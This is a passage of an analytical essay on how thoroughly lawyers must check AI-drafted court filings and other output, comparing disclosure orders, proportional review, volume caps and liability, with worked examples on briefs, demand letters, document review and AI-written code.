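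Henry Baskerville, a Colorado trial lawyer and an enthusiastic user of an AI platform for lawyers, thinks orders to label AI-generated text in court filings do more harm than good. His *Rule 11 Is enough* quotes one that he says Colorado judges are entering more and more often. It requires a notice on the first page of any filing that AI helped to generate, and the signer must also identify the AI-generated parts, for instance by page and line. Baskerville has AI write a first draft, then cuts, rewrites and reorders it and adds his own research, so he couldn't say which lines of the final brief came from AI. He points out that no court has ever asked which sentences a summer clerk drafted. He also fears that the labels would expose confidential work, since some of his clients send him material they prepared with AI.

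His practical objection is convincing against line-by-line labels, but a one-line notice on the first page avoids most of it. Such a notice becomes less useful as AI spreads, because once most papers carry it, it no longer helps a judge choose which ones to check. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private firms in the United States already used generative AI for at least one purpose.

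### Effort in proportion to the tool and the task

*Formal Opinion 512*, the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics guidance, differs from the standing orders in that the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task" (quoted in Williams). A lawyer who uses a tool built for legal work, or who uses AI for a small task such as generating ideas, may need to check less, particularly if earlier experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer has a large set of long contracts to summarise. If she tests the tool on some of them and the summaries are accurate, she may not need to read all the rest herself.

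The argument for checking in proportion to risk assumes that people check in order to find errors. Since tools make more errors at some tasks than at others, equal effort on every item would waste time on safe items and neglect dangerous ones. The rule that a check is worthwhile when d × p × H exceeds c also implies that effort should vary. The argument's weak point is that the signer must know roughly how often the tool fails.

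The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who has used a legal research tool before, thinks it works well and has never seen it invent a case. Under Opinion 512, she might conclude that she can check its case law less carefully. But if she seldom looked up its citations, she would have missed any cases it invented. If she had instead looked up all 600 citations in twenty briefs and found no fakes, the rule of three suggests that the tool's error rate is probably below one in 200. At the costs assumed earlier, a two-minute lookup is worth doing until the rate falls below about one in 475, so even this record doesn't justify skipping it.

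The record also goes out of date. Opinion 512 itself calls these tools "a rapidly moving target", which is hard to reconcile with treating past experience as a reason to check less. The article objects that the contracts example leaves out how important the contracts are, whether the tested contracts resemble the rest, and whether the tool might change between the test and the real work.

These objections are good, but they don't refute a proportional standard. The article itself concludes that lawyers should verify AI output "according to risk", which is proportional. Its standard differs from Opinion 512 in requiring recent evidence from the same kind of documents, and in not allowing lighter checking of citations, quotations and holdings.

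Proportionality can also raise the duty to check when AI makes checking easier. *The More You Avoid AI, the More You Violate the Model Rules*, a UC Irvine Law Review note, argues that better AI changes what it is reasonable to expect of lawyers. If software can look up forty citations in a minute, a lawyer who skips the check has less excuse than one who would have needed an afternoon in a library. In 2024, a task force of New York's state bar association raised the possibility of a duty to use AI, according to Williams.

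### New York's rule and the missing error rates

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) combines a minimum duty with a proportionate one. It added Part 161 to the state's court rules, effective 1 June 2026. Part 161 applies to papers in civil and criminal cases but not to evidence. Its stated policy is that courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI or require them to disclose it, because a signer's duties apply whatever tool the signer used.

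Any court may still adopt its own rule on AI, and Part 161 offers a model. Under it, people who use an AI tool should understand its capabilities and limitations. They must review the paper carefully and check for themselves that nothing in it, such as a case or a statute, is made up. By signing, they certify that they made this review and that the paper "contains no such fabricated or fictitious content".

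That last certificate goes further than Rule 11, under which a signer vouches only for a belief formed after reasonable inquiry. Under a literal reading, a New York signer who looked up every case and still missed one fake has certified something untrue. Under the model rule, the court "may" impose a sanction, so a judge can excuse the careful signer but doesn't have to.

The committee that drafted Part 161 first asked whether New York needed a rule, since the state's courts could already punish false statements and frivolous arguments. It also advised against a separate rule for the commercial courts, mainly because it wanted any such rule to apply throughout the court system. But Part 161 lets each court decide whether to adopt the model rule, so a lawyer may have to follow it in some courts but not others.

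Williams, who works at one of New York's appeals courts, criticises the state's rules and guidance for requiring signers to judge how much review is appropriate without giving them the information to do so. They need to know how often the tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Nobody has measured all three for the legal tasks that lawyers now give to generative AI, and the state bar association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available. Institutions have responded with training courses, checklists, written policies and certificates, which can show that a review took place but not whether it worked.

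Williams lists five things that a lawyer can do when checking is expensive:

1. refuse the task;
2. do it without the tool;
3. use the tool only for the parts that she can check;
4. check everything, even if that means redoing the work;
5. check what she can, accept the remaining risk and sign.

The rules permit all five options, though some could still lead to sanctions. Without error rates, a lawyer who chooses the fifth cannot show that the remaining risk was small.

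This criticism applies much more to some checks than to others. Williams accepts that checking citations is a defined task with adequate tools, and a lawyer doesn't need an exact error rate to know that a two-minute lookup is worthwhile. An error rate would matter a great deal in deciding whether to spend three hours searching for missing authority. The model rule's certificate covers only fabricated content, not missing authority. The lack of evidence therefore does little to weaken New York's minimum requirement, but it leaves the state's requirement to understand a tool's limitations with little practical content.

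Williams wants computer scientists and lawyers to build shared benchmarks, and software that lets an organisation test a tool on its own files. This worked for document review, where the two professions developed the methods together and courts accepted the results. Doing the same for briefs will be harder, because experts disagree about what makes a legal argument correct.

### No more output than the signer can check

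When time is limited, a minimum checking time per item caps the number of items a signer can properly sign. If each item needs t hours of checking and the signer has T hours, the cap is T/t. A lawyer who can spend thirty hours a week on review and needs five minutes for each complaint can sign at most 360 a week. Hiring a second reviewer would double that, and so would a tool that halved the checking time without letting more errors through.

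None of the mass-filing rulings sets a numerical limit, but they imply one. The Eleventh Circuit told a lawyer who could not handle thousands of smokers' suits that he should have found help or brought fewer, and Judge McNulty would not accept a signature from a lawyer who had spent four seconds on a complaint. The judges assumed that the signer controlled the number of filings and was therefore responsible for any shortage of time.

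The main advantage of a cap on how many papers a lawyer may sign is that courts can enforce it without finding an error. They can divide the hours in a week by the number of papers the lawyer signed. If the rule instead sets a minimum amount of checking per paper, a judge usually learns of a breach only after a skipped check has let an error through.

However, a cap also keeps out good items. The lawyer for the smokers had some clients with valid claims, and under a strict limit some of them would have lost their only chance to sue. A signer could reduce this loss by sorting the items with a quick check before deciding which to drop, as a search of death records would have done for the smokers. Large firms could also evade a cap by adding junior lawyers who sign without reading, and a cap doesn't limit the total when thousands of people each file one complaint.

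### Free choice, with the signer paying for the harm

Courts could also ignore how much a signer checked and make the signer pay for all the harm an error causes. If damages are raised to account for errors that nobody discovers, a signer who wants to save money will make every check that is worth its cost. Xu and colleagues proved a version of this for employees who supervise AI. The judge decides only whether the paper was wrong and how much harm the error did, which avoids the uncertainty about what "reasonable" means.

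Liability also accounts for volume, which a duty of reasonable care does not. Suppose a firm earns $12 from each demand letter it sends. One letter in twenty is wrong and does $1,000 of harm, and a $5 review catches 80% of the wrong ones. The review is worthwhile because it prevents $40 of expected harm per letter, but each reviewed letter still does $10 of harm on average.

If the law requires only a reasonable review, the firm pays $5, earns $12 and sends as many letters as it can. But each letter costs the firm and its recipients $15 in total, so people would be better off without it. If the firm had to pay for the remaining harm, it would lose $3 on every letter and would stop. Cheap drafting makes this more important, because more letters become profitable for the firm when each costs less to produce.

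No court has adopted pure liability for AI errors, but Rodriguez would move Rule 11 part of the way. Under the draft amendments, judges could award legal fees without a party's motion for sanctions, and could compensate parties for the work of showing that an authority is fake. The amendments would also remove the safe harbour for fake authorities, so an opponent who found one could go to the judge at once with a sworn account of the searches made. Rodriguez quotes a judge's complaint that one side can create "a fake legal brief at the click of a button" while the opponent and the court must work through every citation. Federal trial judges may be sympathetic, since 55% of those surveyed in 2005 thought that Rule 11 should compensate as well as deter.

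The greatest difficulty for liability is that victims often don't know they have been harmed. Someone who pays a debt they never owed, because a letter looked official, will not bring a claim. Money is also a poor remedy for some errors, such as a false citation that helps get someone deported. And some signers can't pay, so a larger fine doesn't change what they do.

### Whether Rule 11 needs rewriting

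Greaves (2026), in *Limits of the Reasonable Inquiry*, calls the present standard "woefully unequipped" to deal with AI and wants the rule amended, for three main reasons. The usual ways of finding out whether a new technology works well enough to rely on don't apply to AI. Mistakes that people and AI make together disrupt the usual ways of assigning blame. And because nobody can see how a generative model reached its result, a lawyer cannot inquire into its legal reasoning as the rule requires. She adds that even if such an inquiry were possible, the profession has not agreed on what would be reasonable.

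Her point about blame is the weakest, because Rule 11 holds the signer responsible no matter what caused the error. In *In re Taylor*, the Third Circuit sanctioned a lawyer who had trusted a computer system that nobody would take responsibility for, without needing to work out how the system had failed.

The point about hidden reasoning rests on confusing an argument's origin with its quality. A judge reading a brief wants to know whether the cases exist and support the conclusion. A lawyer can check that without knowing how the model chose its words, just as a partner can check an associate's work without knowing the associate's thoughts. The hidden process does affect how much checking is proportionate, because a lawyer who doesn't know why a tool fails will find it hard to predict where it will fail next.

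Baskerville takes the opposite view from Greaves. He argues that the signer's certificate works regardless of who or what wrote the first draft, so judges should enforce it against careless lawyers and leave the others alone. The New York court applied the existing rule in *Mata*, and in November 2023 a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer who had filed fictitious citations from ChatGPT. Baskerville considers Colorado's conduct rules a better model than labelling orders. The Colorado Supreme Court amended those rules in January 2026 to state that the growing role of technology "does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities under these Rules".

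The record on invented citations supports Baskerville. Judges have sanctioned dozens of lawyers under the existing text, and few signers could now claim they didn't know to look up a case. But his article is about labels, and it doesn't cover how much a signer must check when checking everything is impossible. Greaves is right that no consensus exists on that.

An amendment might not make expectations clearer. The 1983 rewrite was meant to, but two years later federal judges still disagreed about the same facts. Detailed text would also become outdated quickly. Williams notes that the New York City Bar Association deliberately kept its guidance general because the tools change so fast. Committee guidance of the kind Rodriguez proposes is probably a better place for specific checks, since it can give examples without writing them into the rule.

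### Who bears the cost of a strict duty

Low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a 2022 figure that Williams cites. For many of them, a chatbot is the only help available. New York's signing rules apply to them just as they do to lawyers. Where a judge has adopted the model rule, a tenant who drafts an answer with AI must understand the tool's limitations and certify a careful review. Legal aid organisations face a similar burden. In a 2025 survey, 74% of legal aid professionals reported using AI, and a New York bar report advises such organisations to measure error rates themselves. They have less money and fewer technical staff for this than large firms.

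The burden depends on the check. A tenant with ten citations can look them all up in a free database in twenty minutes, and it isn't harsh to expect her to. Deciding whether each case supports her argument takes training she doesn't have. Courts can already make this distinction, because the factors in *Thomas* include whether the signer is a party without a lawyer. A sensible judge would expect her to look up the cases but would forgive an honest misreading of them.

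A proportional duty is harder for her to meet than it seems, because she is badly placed to judge a tool's reliability. Liability would ruin her or, if she has nothing, not affect her. A cap rarely limits her, because she has only one case, but it could be severe for a legal aid office.

Suppose 300 tenants face eviction, and the office's lawyer has time to review 100 AI-drafted answers. A tenant keeps the home 40% of the time with a reviewed answer, 25% with an unreviewed one and 5% with none. If a cap limits the office to answers she has reviewed, about 50 of the 300 tenants keep their homes. If she also sends out the other 200 drafts unreviewed, about 90 do. These figures are invented, and the gap disappears if unreviewed drafts are no better than filing nothing. But when the alternative is no help, a less thorough check can be better than refusing the work. The lawyer could avoid signing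 answers she hasn't checked by having those 200 tenants sign for themselves, although that would pass the duty to check on to them.

Relaxing the duty for everyone would be a mistake, because poor people are also targets of unchecked output. Most people whom debt collectors sue in bulk never answer the suit, and in those cases a lenient standard for the firms suing them would mean nobody finds the errors. The access objection supports leniency for people with few resources, not for high-volume signers.

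### The four answers on four tasks

The answers often agree about easy checks and differ most when full checking is expensive. Four tasks show where they part. The times and rates are illustrative:

- A lawyer has six hours to check a brief with 40 citations. A lookup takes two minutes and reading a case takes ten.
- A law firm wants to send 10,000 AI-drafted demand letters over a lawyer's name. A proper review takes five minutes.
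- A company must search a million documents for a lawsuit. A person can review 50 an hour.
- AI systems write 200 changes a day to a company's software. Five engineers each have three hours a day to review changes before merging them, which means adding them to the shared program. Each review takes 20 minutes, and a fifth of the changes affect payments or passwords.

| Task | Floor | Proportion | Cap | Liability |
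|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-citation brief | Eight hours of checking, two more than she has | 40 lookups, then the 28 most important cases | 30 citations, all fully checked | Depends on the fine and the chance of discovery |
| 10,000 letters | 833 hours of lawyers' time | A close check of the template, software checks of every name and amount, and a sample | 480 letters a week for one full-time reviewer | Very little checking, because few recipients complain |
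| A million documents | 20,000 hours | AI review and a random sample, which takes about 48 hours | Doesn't fit, because the signer doesn't set the volume | Very little checking, because the opponent can't see what is missing |
| 200 code changes a day | 45 merged if each needs human review, or all 200 if the floor is automated tests | Tests on all 200, human review of the 40 risky ones and 5 others | 45 merged | Fairly careful checking, because the company suffers from most of its own errors |

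For the brief, a floor, proportion and a cap all require the forty lookups, as does liability if fines are high enough. They differ over the twelve cases that the lawyer has no time to read. Under a floor, she must get more time or cut the brief, so in practice a floor works like a cap. Under proportion, she may leave the cases unread only if the tool seldom misstates cases. At the costs assumed earlier, reading a case is worthwhile unless fewer than one in 80 contains a misstatement. If the rate is 3%, it is above that threshold and the chance that at least one of the twelve is wrong is about 31%, so she must also cut some of them under proportion.

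The rival answers disagree most about the letters. Reviewing them all would cost $250,000 at $300 an hour. If 1% are wrong and each wrong letter does $200 of harm, the total harm is $20,000, so on cost alone a lawyer shouldn't read every letter. Rule 11 doesn't apply, because nobody files the letters in court. Under the debt-collection cases, however, a lawyer's name on a letter is misleading if no lawyer considered the debt. Checking a sample can't meet that standard, because no lawyer would have considered the debts in the remaining letters. The firm could satisfy both concerns by doing a proportionate amount of checking and leaving the lawyer's name off the letters.

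Liability would not make the firm pay for all the harm its wrong letters cause. Each wrong letter does $200 of harm, so if only one wronged recipient in fifty sues, each one who sues would have to recover $10,000 to cover the total. The debt-collection statute allows at most $1,000 without proof of loss, so the firm would expect to pay about $20 per wrong letter, leaving aside legal fees.

For the documents, the law already sets a proportional duty. A floor would keep ten people busy for a year, while Rule 26(g) requires only a reasonable effort in view of the stakes. A cap makes no sense when the opponent's requests determine how much there is to search, though the company can ask the judge to narrow them. Liability works poorly because only the company can check what it discarded. Requiring the company to hand over the results of its sample would give the opponent a better chance of detecting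 a bad search.

No court rule governs the code, so the company can choose among these answers. A human floor and a cap both hold it to 45 changes a day and waste most of what the AI systems produce. Proportion allows all 200, but automated tests are the only check on 155 of them. If 1% of those contain a defect that the tests miss, the company merges at least one bad change on about four days in five. It may accept this if engineers can quickly undo a change, which is much easier than undoing a court order that relied on a false case. Liability also works better here than on the other tasks, because the company bears the losses from its own breakdowns and has a record of who merged what. That advantage disappears when a defect leaks customers' data, since the customers bear much of the loss and may never find out what caused it.
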